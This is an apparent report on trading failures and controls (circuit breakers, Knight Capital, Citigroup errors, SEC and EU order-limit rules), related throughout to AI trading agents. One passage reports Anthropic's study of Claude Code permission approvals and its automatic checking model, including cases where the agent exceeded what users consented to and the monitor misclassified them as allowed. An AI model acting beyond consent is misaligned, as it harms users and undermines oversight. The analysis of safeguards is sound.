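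The halts kept each trade within its band but interfered with one another. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its shares because arbitrageurs trade one against the other. That morning, many shares opened late and trading in many funds repeatedly stopped and restarted, so arbitrageurs could not tell what a fund was worth or hedge a purchase of it. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The exchanges later changed the reopening rules so that a paused security now stays closed everywhere until its listing exchange reopens it.

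The market-wide breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt (Eastern) | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −5.2% |

The index never reached the 13% level, but on three of the four days it closed lower than it had been when the halt began. A working group convened by the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges were assessing their own rules, and no one can know what would have happened without the halts, but trading did resume in an orderly way each time.

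### Do pauses calm a market or hurry it?

During the flash crash, trading paused in the futures market but not in the stock market, which allows a rare comparison. CME Group pointed out that the two markets had fallen almost in step until 2:45:28 pm. Then E-mini futures stopped falling while the stock market continued down. Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short pauses, followed by an auction. They argue that buyers who hesitate to act alone are more willing to return if everyone has to submit orders for the same moment.

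CME Group had an interest in praising its own safeguard, though, and the recovery has another possible explanation. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some SPY trades were arriving later and later during the crash, so traders were seeing old prices as if they were new. The data feed began to label these reports as late when the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the five-second pause, and the recovery followed immediately. Traders may have returned because they could trust their data again. The pause may also have given the data time to catch up, in which case both explanations are partly right.

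The main objection to pauses is the "magnet effect". If the index is down 6% and trading will stop at 7%, a fund that has to raise cash today may sell at once rather than risk being locked in. Its sales push the index closer to the halt, which gives other investors the same reason to sell. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, models this effect mathematically. In the model, prices become more volatile near the threshold, and the market is more likely to fall that far than it would be without a halt.

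In January 2016, China's new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January the market reached the 7% limit about six minutes after the first halt ended. On 7 January it took about two minutes, and the regulator suspended the scheme that night, acknowledging a magnet effect. The market had other reasons to fall, including a weakening currency, so the breaker was probably not the only cause. But because the two limits were only two percentage points apart, anyone who needed to sell had a strong reason to do so immediately, before the market closed for the day. The American limits of 7% and 13% are six points apart.

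A five-second pause is a long time for a high-frequency trader, but an AI agent that needs 240 seconds to decide would not have finished one decision. It could send an order after trading reopened based on prices from before the pause. A five-minute LULD pause leaves time for one new decision, if the agent's software alerts it that trading has stopped.

### Losses without a halt

LULD compares the current price with the average of the last five minutes, so a steady decline can fail to trigger a pause. If a stock falls by 0.5% every minute, it loses 26% in an hour, but the five-minute average is only a little over 1% above the current price. Even allowing for the delay in updating the reference price, the stock stays well inside a 5% band. Very fast moves can also be too small to trigger a pause. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) cites a collection of 18,520 miniature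 crashes and spikes in US stocks, for which the minimum change was 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. In one simulation, language-model agents crashed a whole market without triggering a pause.

The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) mechanism covers stocks and exchange-traded funds during regular hours, but not options or evening sessions.

An account can lose money even if the price does not move. Suppose an agent has $20,000 and trades every 240 seconds, alternately putting everything into one stock and selling it all. The gap between the buying and selling price is 0.1%, so each round trip costs $20. In a trading day of six and a half hours, the agent can complete 48 round trips, costing $960, or nearly 5% of the account. Because the stock's price has not moved, the exchange has no reason to pause trading in it. Only the broker or the customer can stop the agent, for instance with a limit on the number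 of orders or on the day's loss.

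## Knight Capital, 2012: a faulty software release

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a program at the US broker Knight Capital traded 397 million shares in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. No limit on the number of orders or on the firm's total position stopped it. Knight lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue within days.

The most detailed account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the order that settled its case on 16 October 2013. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. But Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that Knight's chief executive had already given the same basic explanation, that a software bug triggered "dormant" code.

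### Old code in the order router

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Many of its orders went through SMARS, an order router, a program that decides where to send an order and in what pieces. The incoming order is called the parent order, and the pieces are called child orders. If a customer wants 500 shares and no exchange has that many on offer, the router might send out five child orders for 100 shares each.

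A router has to stop sending child orders once they have filled the parent order. Power Peg, an old function in SMARS, used a counter to add up the shares bought so far and stopped sending orders when the total reached 500.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. After that, Power Peg, if activated, would keep sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already bought. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change, presumably because no one expected it to run again.

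In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was preparing a new programme for small investors' orders, which Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) describes as partly an attempt to take business from Knight. The SEC approved the programme on 3 July, and Knight had to adapt its router by the planned start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. A "yes" marked an order for the NYSE programme on servers with the new code, but activated Power Peg on servers with the old code.

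Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. Installing software in stages usually helps because a fault can show up on one server before it reaches the rest. It revealed nothing in this case, probably because customers had no reason to send orders for the programme before it started.

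### Ninety-seven emails and forty-five minutes

On 1 August some customers sent Knight orders for pre-market trading. From about 8:01 am these orders caused one of Knight's internal systems to send a group of employees emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of these emails by 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

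A person had time to respond during those 89 minutes. An engineer who read the first email and knew that Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier would have had good reason to check the servers. But each member of a group can assume that someone else will handle an email, and these employees may have received many similar messages that were harmless. Knight would have been safer sending the error to one named person on duty and keeping the router disconnected until that person had cleared it.

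When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers processed their orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but could not pass this on to the router. The child orders resulted in over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

In 75 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of all trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012).

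Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account holding them also received trades from other sources. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

One attempted repair made matters worse. Because the trouble had started with the new software, the team did a rollback, returning the seven servers that had it to the earlier version. But the earlier version contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so those seven servers developed the same fault as the eighth. If the servers shared incoming orders equally, eight times as many new orders reached the faulty code after the rollback.

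A rollback is safe only if everything the old software depends on also returns to its old state. Knight would also have had to clear the flag on incoming orders, and the team would have needed to understand the fault to know that. Disconnecting the router would have worked without a diagnosis, but it would have interrupted service to customers. Knight disabled the faulty program by 10:15, according to Fortune.

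### Why Knight could not reverse the trades

Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it owed $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold without owning. The next day it announced that it had closed these positions at a loss of $440 million (Popper, 2012, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*). In October it put the trading loss at $457.6 million, or $461.1 million with related costs (Knight Capital Group, 2012).

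The NYSE reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, including Wizzard, according to The Trade. The SEC refused to reverse Knight's trades, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Outlines Tech Roundtable Agenda*. The exchanges' rules on clearly erroneous trades depend on the price, and most of Knight's trades were at prices that were not absurd.

Goldman Sachs was luckier on 20 August 2013, when a configuration error turned some of its contingent options orders into live orders at $1 each. About 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the market opening. The exchanges later cancelled or repriced many of these trades under their rules on clearly erroneous transactions, according to the SEC. Both firms had put faulty software into use, but a trade at $1 is much easier to recognise as a mistake than one near the market price.

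The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said that the trading pauses introduced after the flash crash had helped limit the impact, according to CMS's *SEC* (2012). The pauses may well have spared other investors some bad prices, but they did much less for Knight, because its router could still trade all the other stocks when one was paused.

On 6 August, a group of investors paid $400 million for preferred shares convertible into about 73% of the company. Knight disclosed this in a filing quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), and claimed in the same filing that its brokerage subsidiaries had met their capital requirements at all times. The SEC later found "significant net capital problems". It fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013), which requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they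 send to the market.

### Missing and unconnected controls

Knight did check orders before they reached SMARS. The table covers the controls that could have caught a fault in the router itself.

| Control | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Second person's check of the release | None for SMARS |
| Test of the unused code | None after Knight moved the counter in 2005 |
| Alert before the market opened | 97 emails that nobody had the job of reading |
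| Comparison of orders entering and leaving the router | None |
| Price limit | 9.5% from the market price, but not for orders like the 212, which arrived before the open for the opening auction |
| Position limit on the account that received the trades | $2 million, with no link to order entry |
| Firm-wide limit tied to order entry | None |
| Position monitor | A screen that sent no alerts, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
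| Written procedure for stopping | None |

Checking the release would have been the easiest control. A second technician could have done it in minutes, and a short script comparing the files on all eight servers would take seconds. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the incident. Such a check catches only faulty installations, though. It would have missed a mistake in the new code itself if the code had been copied correctly, because all eight servers would have matched.

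Comparing the orders that enter and leave the router would catch more. If the parent order is for 500 shares and the child orders have already bought 500, any further child order is wrong, whatever caused it. This comparison would miss a mistaken parent order. A position limit can catch either error once the position is large enough.

Knight already had a $2 million position limit for the account, but the position grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. Knight's senior staff could see the real position on a screen, unlike at Société Générale, where fictitious trades kept the breach out of the risk figures. To enforce the limit, they had to remember it, notice that the account was above it, and find someone who could stop the router.

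The limit at least applied to the gross position, which was the right measure. Across the firm, purchases came to $3.5 billion and sales to $3.15 billion, so a limit on the net position would have applied to only $350 million, about a nineteenth of the gross position of $6.65 billion.

One of Knight's trading groups already used strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, so the firm knew how to build such a control. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved but did not consider broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Its compliance review was also too narrow, because staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked but did not check whether any were missing.

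### What an earlier stop would have saved

The exposure formula multiplies the rate of orders by their average value and by the time it takes to stop them. The SEC counted completed trades rather than orders, and 4 million trades in 45 minutes is about 1,480 a second. Knight's final positions came to $6.65 billion, counting the shares it held and the shares it owed, which is about $1,660 for each trade. The formula then gives:

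**1,480 trades per second × $1,660 × 2,700 seconds ≈ $6.6 billion**

Each minute, on average, Knight traded 8.8 million shares, added $148 million to its positions and lost $10.2 million. The table uses these averages to give estimates for if trading had stopped earlier. The $100 million limit is hypothetical, but Knight had set the $2 million limit for the account.

| When trading stops | Shares traded | Position left | Loss |
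|---|---|---|---|
| After 45 minutes, as happened | 397 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |
| After 10 minutes | 88 million | $1.48 billion | $102 million |
| After 1 minute | 8.8 million | $148 million | $10 million |
| At an automatic limit of $100 million (41 seconds) | 6 million | $100 million | $7 million |
| At an automatic limit of $2 million (0.8 seconds) | 120,000 | $2 million | $140,000 |

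These figures are approximate because the loss depended on how Knight unwound its positions. Popper reported that Knight appears to have lost the money by selling shares back at lower prices after its own buying had pushed prices up. One minute of buying would have moved prices less, so selling those shares would probably have cost less than $10 million. The rate of trading was also probably not steady, because of the rollback.

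The data firm Nanex suggested another source of the loss. International Business Times reported its theory that Knight's program kept buying at the higher price sellers were asking and selling at the lower price buyers were offering. In shares of the energy company Exelon, this happened about 40 times a second. If Nanex was right, Knight lost a little on each pair of trades. The total value it traded would also have been higher than $6.65 billion, because purchases and sales of the same stock cancel out in the final positions. Nanex did not have Knight's records, and both explanations could be partly right.

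A hard block at $2 million might have been impractical, because the account held trades from several sources and the block could have stopped the router on a busy day when nothing was wrong. But a block at $100 million would still have prevented about 98% of the loss.

Knight's position limits also did not include orders still waiting in the market. If a limit counts only completed trades and the count runs a tenth of a second late, another 148 trades, worth about $245,000 in total, get through at Knight's average rate.

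Five months before Knight's failure, Clark and Ranjan (2012) published interviews with nine trading firms in *How Do Proprietary Trading Firms Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* One firm had experienced a fault similar to Knight's, in which an algorithm failed to log the confirmations of its orders, so the trading platform kept sending more sell orders. The firm's risk platform, which checked trades after they left the trading platform, detected the problem within seconds and shut down trading. The account is the firm's own and the paper does not give the loss, but the incident shows that an automatic stop of this kind was already in use. Most of the nine firms also limited the number of orders they could send in a given period, which the Chicago Fed later listed among the controls that might have contained Knight's loss.

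All nine had a kill switch, though most of the switches needed a person to operate them. At an SEC roundtable after the Knight incident, industry panellists asked for kill switches with several thresholds, and for time to communicate and explain before a switch cut a firm off, according to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*. Their request was reasonable, since wrongly disconnecting a broker of Knight's size would disrupt many customers. But at Knight's average rate of loss, a five-minute conversation would have cost about $50 million. A firm can avoid most of that loss if its automatic limit blocks new orders before the conversation starts.

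### What carries over to AI agents

Knight's fault was deterministic. On a server with the old code, an order with the flag set to "yes" would have started the runaway buying every time. An engineer could have reproduced the fault on a test machine with a single order, corrected the code and used the same order to confirm the repair.

An AI agent may not repeat an error when given the same input again. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake at random in one decision out of 500. It has about an 82% chance (0.998^100) of getting through a test of 100 decisions without a mistake. If it then trades live and decides every four minutes, it will make about 97 decisions a day and, on average, about one serious mistake a week. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 500, a tester would need about 1,500 decisions in a row without a mistake, and would have to start again after any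 change to the model or its instructions.

Even a reproducible fault can be missed or be hard to diagnose, though. Knight could have found the problem at any time in seven years, but it never ran the test. On the morning of the failure, the technology team could not work out what the code was doing while it was trading.

A single agent would not place orders as fast as Knight's system did. At 97 orders per trading day, it would need about 160 years to place 4 million. But an agent's orders pass through ordinary software on their way to the market, and a router like SMARS can turn one sensible order into thousands of unwanted ones. Checking the agent's decisions would not reveal this, because the fault would be in the router.

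Rollbacks are at least as risky with agents. Suppose a broker changes its order tool so that the number the agent enters means dollars instead of shares, and updates the agent's instructions to match. A fault appears, and an engineer restores the old tool but forgets to restore the old instructions. The agent enters 500, meaning $500, but the tool orders 500 shares, which cost $10,000 at $20 a share. To avoid this, the broker should first block new orders, then restore the tool, the instructions and the model version together, whether a person or an AI coding agent made the change.

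Power Peg's counter was also part of the program it was supposed to stop, and a change made for another purpose disabled the counter. An agent that relies on its own notes to track how much it has bought has a similar weakness. A position limit in the broker's code uses the account's holdings and open orders, so it applies whether a misplaced counter or a misread news story produced the next order. With a hard limit of $5,000 on any one stock, the broker would have rejected the mistaken $10,000 order before it reached the market.

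## Citigroup, 2020 and 2022: approvals and warnings that people passed

Nobody double-checked the software release that brought down Knight Capital. At Citibank, two people checked a colleague's entry for a loan payment on 11 August 2020, but the bank still sent out about $894 million by mistake. In May 2022, a trader at another Citigroup company clicked past hundreds of warnings and mistakenly sent $189 billion of sell orders to a trading algorithm.

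### Three people and one payment

Citibank was the administrative agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. In August 2020 it had to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest while some of them exchanged their part of the loan for a new one. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the bank's software, Flexcube, calculated the interest and routed the payments. To complete the exchange in Flexcube, staff had to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They then had to divert the principal, the sum Revlon had borrowed, to an internal "wash account" so that it stayed in the bank.

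Citibank required three people to process the payment. According to the trial court's opinion of February 2021, an employee of a contractor in India entered it, a colleague checked it, and a senior manager at Citibank in Delaware gave the final approval. The screen had three fields for diverting the money, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". The wash account's number belonged in all three, but the first employee entered it only under "principal". The label made this look correct, and the other two also believed it was. The manager's approval email noted that the principal was going to the wash account. Flexcube warned that funds would leave the bank, but the warning did not include the amount, and everyone expected the interest to leave.

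Extra approvers help only if they are likely to catch different mistakes. Suppose each of three people misses one faulty payment in ten. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but if the misses all come from misunderstanding the same field, they will still miss one in ten. Approvers may also read less carefully when they know two colleagues are checking, so more faulty payments would get through.

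Checking the payment against a different source would have worked better. Citibank sent about 115 times the interest due, and most of it was the bank's own money, because Revlon had not repaid the principal. Software could have compared the total with the interest due or with the amount received from Revlon, and blocked the payment.

Citibank found the error the next day and asked for the money back. It recovered about $385 million, according to the legal research service Midpage, but other lenders refused. The trial court let them keep roughly $500 million, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022.

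The three people were reviewing a payment rather than a trade, and no market price was moving while they looked at the screen. The case is good evidence that approval can fail even without time pressure. Banks also use this maker-checker procedure for large trades, where a reviewer would usually have less time.

### A value in the quantity field

The trading error happened on 2 May 2022 at Citigroup Global Markets, the group's international brokerage in London. The FCA investigated it, as did the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give nearly identical accounts of the morning. The firm did not dispute the FCA's findings.

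A client had asked the firm to trade futures on a world share index. To hedge part of the resulting exposure, a trader planned to sell $58 million of European shares. The tool for breaking the index down into individual shares was unavailable, so the trader used the desk's order system directly. The system had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. At about $7,684 a unit, this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended value.

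The trader checked the order's size but looked at only one figure, which the software should have calculated by multiplying the number of units by the previous day's closing price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader took this for a sale of $58 million, although other fields on the screen displayed the correct total. Leaving the field empty would have been safer than using a made-up price, because nobody could have mistaken an empty field for confirmation.

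At 8:56 am, a pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18. To read them all, the trader would have had to scroll through 40 screens, which the system did not require. Sixty-five warnings concerned hard blocks and the rest soft blocks. The most useful should have been the one for the soft block on any basket worth more than $100 million. According to the PRA, it was at the bottom of the list. Because the price data were missing, it showed only that the system could not find the basket's value.

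The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them. A final confirmation box then displayed the 291 remaining orders and their total value of about $196 billion. This message was much shorter than the earlier warnings and, unlike them, showed the correct value clearly, but the trader clicked "OK".

### Fourteen minutes of selling

| London time | Event |
|---|---|
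| 8:48 | The desk that monitors internal orders hands over to another desk because of planned leave |
| 8:54 | The trader enters the basket |
| 8:56 | The trader overrides the soft warnings and confirms the orders |
| 8:56:40 | The orders start reaching the algorithm, which produces 284 alerts about large orders in six seconds |
| About 9:01 | An index of European shares is just over 4% below its previous close |
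| 9:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position |
| 9:10:30 | The trader cancels the orders after several attempts |
| 9:31 | A second monitoring team emails the covering desk |
| About 1:30 pm | The second team, having had no reply, follows up |

The covering desk, which normally monitored orders from outside clients, did not escalate any of the 284 alerts. When the market fell, its staff answered clients' questions, telephoned other desks and read the news to find the cause, while the alerts were on their own monitoring system. The desk they were covering for had been short of staff, with one job unfilled for a year.

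The second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts that reported suspended orders, leaving the team with only eight. The team sent its email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

The trader found the mistake in the desk's risk figures while checking that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The figures should have shown a long position of $1.075 billion, but they showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. Unlike the pop-up, this screen conflicted with a specific position that the trader expected to see.

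The firm lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million for failings that included breaches of UK rules on algorithmic trading. Both fines were reduced by 30% because the firm settled.

### What stopped the rest of the basket

The FCA's figures make it possible to work out how much of the $444 billion each control stopped.

| What happened to the orders | Value | Share |
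|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system rejected them | $248 billion | 55.9% |
| The algorithm's system refused them because data were missing or markets were closed | $7 billion | 1.6% |
| Automatic controls suspended them after selling had begun | $163 billion | 36.7% |
| The trader cancelled them | $24.6 billion | 5.5% |
| The algorithm sold the shares | $1.4 billion | 0.3% |

The shares are approximate because nearly all the orders the algorithm received had sold a little before they stopped. The table has no row for the soft blocks because they stopped no orders.

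The table also has no row for the algorithm's slow schedule, although the later controls depended on it. The trader had chosen an algorithm that aims for the day's volume-weighted average price by dividing each order into small pieces and spreading them over the rest of the day. The schedule was meant to get a good price, and it was luck that it also worked as a safety control. The algorithm sold about $100 million a minute on average, so less than 1% of the $189 billion had been sold when the trader cancelled. If selling had continued at that rate until the email at 9:31, the total would have been about $3.5 billion. An algorithm designed to sell immediately would have sold much more of the basket before the suspensions and the cancellation.

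The hard blocks stopped more than anything else, although the firm had set them very high. The limit on a single stock was $2 billion, about 34 times the value of the whole intended basket. The 291 orders that got through averaged $670 million.

The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, which would have rejected the entire basket. A limit of 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume would also have rejected it, but the London order system applied that limit to orders sent straight to exchanges and not to those sent through the algorithm. The firm added both limits for the algorithm's orders on 13 May, eleven days after the error. It had already cut the single-stock limit to $250 million.

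A $4 billion limit is still loose for a $58 million basket. If a trader types one extra zero, the basket is worth $580 million and passes. With two extra zeros, it is worth $5.8 billion and the system rejects it. The single-stock limit would probably not catch the smaller mistake, because $580 million spread over 349 stocks averages less than $2 million each. A lower limit for this desk would catch it, but would also interrupt the desk when it had a good reason to trade more.

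Another control suspended an order if the stock's price had moved 15% since the order arrived. It caught only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The threshold had been 5% until March 2020, when staff raised it because markets were volatile at the start of the pandemic. Nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 error.

### Why people approve by habit

Automation bias is the tendency to trust what a computer displays or recommends over other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without. Those with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than those without it. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable. The Citigroup trader similarly trusted one wrong figure on a screen that displayed the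 right ones elsewhere.

"Alert fatigue" means that people stop reading warnings because most of the earlier ones were harmless. It is a familiar problem in hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous doses and drug combinations. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of these warnings and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many overrides were probably correct, since a doctor may have information that the software lacks. But a person who has correctly dismissed many warnings is less likely to notice one that matters.

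The same Citigroup desk had an early sign of this in November 2020. The PRA reports that a trader closed a pop-up and sent out orders with the wrong price limits, causing a minor loss. The trader said the pop-up appeared often because of market data problems. In August 2020, the firm's internal auditors had found that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks in the order system. Such monitoring could have shown which warnings traders always dismissed, so the firm could remove them or make them hard blocks.

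The best recent data on approving the actions of AI agents come from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval.

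Most permission requests may deserve approval, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

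Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic check, a separate language model that allows or blocks each action. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the automatic check alone.

Anthropic sells the automatic check, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in a test environment, and a customer with her own savings at stake would probably read more carefully. But the stakes were the same throughout the session, so low stakes do not easily explain why the testers got worse as it went on. Some brokers offer an approval screen for an agent's trades, and it could become less effective in the same way once a customer has approved a few dozen sensible orders.

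### How many reviewers 400 agents would need

Suppose that a firm runs 400 AI agents, that each one produces an order every 240 seconds, and that a reviewer needs 30 seconds to read an order properly. The agents produce 6,000 orders an hour and one reviewer can handle 120, so reading them all takes 50 reviewers:

**reviewers needed = agents × seconds per review ÷ seconds between orders = 400 × 30 ÷ 240 = 50**

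Fifty reviewers is a minimum, enough only if nobody takes a break and orders arrive evenly. To keep each reviewer free for a fifth of the time, the firm needs 63.

With only one reviewer, 5,880 orders would be waiting after the first hour, or 49 hours of work. If the firm held those orders, the prices they were based on would be out of date long before anyone approved them. If it released them unread, the reviewer would be checking only 2% of orders. To read every order herself, she would have to spend 0.6 seconds on each.

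Even the full team might catch few mistakes. At 120 orders an hour, each reviewer reaches the fiftieth order after 25 minutes. Past their fiftieth command, Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous ones. If one order in 500 is a serious mistake, the agents make 12 such mistakes an hour, and a team that catches 5% of them will stop about one every hour and forty minutes. Trained reviewers checking trading orders should do better than testers checking coding commands, but they would have to catch ten times the testers' share to stop half of the mistakes.

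### Approving exceptions, mandates or limits

Instead of trying to read 6,000 orders an hour, people could approve only the unusual ones, approve the agent's task in advance, or set the limits within which it trades.

Reviewing only flagged orders can greatly reduce the work. Anthropic's automatic check reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot affect the result. By Anthropic's account, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With the same error rates, a filter for the 400 trading agents would flag about 10 of the 12 mistaken orders each hour, along with 24 sound ones. One person could review those 34 orders in 17 minutes, and would have a reason to keep paying attention because nearly a third would be real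 mistakes. About two mistaken orders an hour would still go through unreviewed, and 52 cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely.

This calculation assumes mistakes happen one at a time. A faulty data feed could cause errors in all 400 agents at once and produce 400 exceptions in four minutes, which would take one reviewer 3 hours and 20 minutes to read. At Citigroup, 284 alerts similarly arrived in six seconds, and none of them blocked an order. An exception should stay blocked until someone approves it, so that a busy or absent reviewer causes a delay instead of an unwanted trade. Combining related alerts would also help, because one message that a single trader had entered $189 billion of sell orders would have been harder to overlook than 284 separate ones.

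A user who approves a mandate agrees in advance to what the agent should do. Users readily reject Claude Code's plans, which suggests that people read a plan more closely than a single request, although some may just have wanted a different plan. An approval can still be stretched to cover actions the user never agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automatic check identified the dangerous action but wrongly classified it as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared version history.

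A customer who tells a trading agent to "reduce my risk" may not want it to sell everything she owns and leave her with a tax bill. "Sell up to $5,000 of these two funds by Friday" is safer because the broker's code can check every part of it, but that instruction is a set of limits rather than a broad mandate.

Limits make the best use of people's time, because a person approves a number once and code applies it to every order. But people have to choose the limits well and keep them up to date. On another Citigroup system, which gave clients automatic price quotes, traders changed the maximum size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, including 31 increases, without the approval the firm's policy required. The PRA found that the traders did not know they needed approval.

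Maker-checker approval suits this task far better than it suits individual orders. The 985 changes came to about 70 a month, so a second person spending ten minutes on each would have needed less than 12 hours a month. The software could also have blocked each change until the reviewer approved it, instead of relying on traders to know the policy. If the reviewer had set expiry dates for temporary changes, the 15% threshold from March 2020 would have returned to 5% automatically unless someone gave a reason to keep it.

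### Interrupting instead of approving

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users more often let the agent work without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often. This may be a better use of their attention, or they may have been giving the agent harder tasks. The Citigroup trader was also better at interrupting than at approving, and passed two warning screens before recognising the error from one unexpected position.

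Interrupting works only if the person can act quickly. In May 2021, an exchange noticed at 2:27 pm that Citigroup was sending it about 600 orders a second in a single stock. The firm had switched off a duplicate check in its order router, and a software bug had switched off other checks with it, including one that should have caught repeated orders. An IT team asked the electronic execution desk for approval before cancelling the parent order, and had stopped the orders by 2:45. By then the router had generated 1,066,493 of them. At 600 a second, about 650,000 came after the exchange noticed the problem.

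The PRA does not say how much of those 18 minutes the approval took. But a firm gains little by requiring a second person's approval to stop a program that is sending hundreds of orders a second. The firm can let anyone on duty stop the program and require the approval to restart it.

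## Rules that require automatic order limits and a kill switch

Hard blocks rejected more than half of Citigroup's mistaken basket in 2022, while soft warnings stopped none of it. Regulations require firms to have such blocks. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange. The European Commission adopted the EU counterpart on 19 July 2016, and it became law as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Regulators usually call it RTS 6. It fills in the details of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading. The UK has kept its own version of RTS 6.

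Both laws are older than AI trading agents. The American rule applies to orders that a broker sends to an exchange, while the European one applies only if a computer algorithm helped to decide the order.

### Why the SEC ended unfiltered access

Only brokers can be members of a US exchange, and each order arrives there under a broker's identifier. By 2010, many brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders themselves under that identifier. These orders passed through the broker's computers under "direct market access" but went straight to the exchange under "sponsored access", which was faster.

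Some brokers offered sponsored access with no checks, which traders called "naked" access. The SEC warned that such a broker could be unaware of trading under its own name and unable to control it. Some brokers relied solely on the customer's assurance that it had controls. The broker was still legally responsible for every order, so a fault in a customer's program could ruin the broker even if its staff had never seen the orders.

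The SEC received 47 comment letters on its proposal, nearly all in support of its aim. Some commenters argued that exchanges should run the checks, because they could treat everyone's orders alike. The SEC kept the duty with brokers but allowed exchanges to add their own checks. Other commenters questioned why the rule should cover a broker's own trading and ordinary customer orders. The SEC covered them anyway, because a typing error or software fault can happen in any kind of trading. Such a fault occurred at Knight Capital less than two years later, when the broker's own router sent the faulty orders.

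The SEC estimated that about 1,375 brokers would initially spend a total of about $114 million to comply, about a quarter of what Knight alone lost in 45 minutes.

### The American rule's limits

The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that exceed a credit or capital threshold "in the aggregate for each customer and the broker or dealer". These controls must also be designed to reject orders that look like errors because they are apparent duplicates or exceed set prices or sizes "on an order-by-order basis or over a short period of time".

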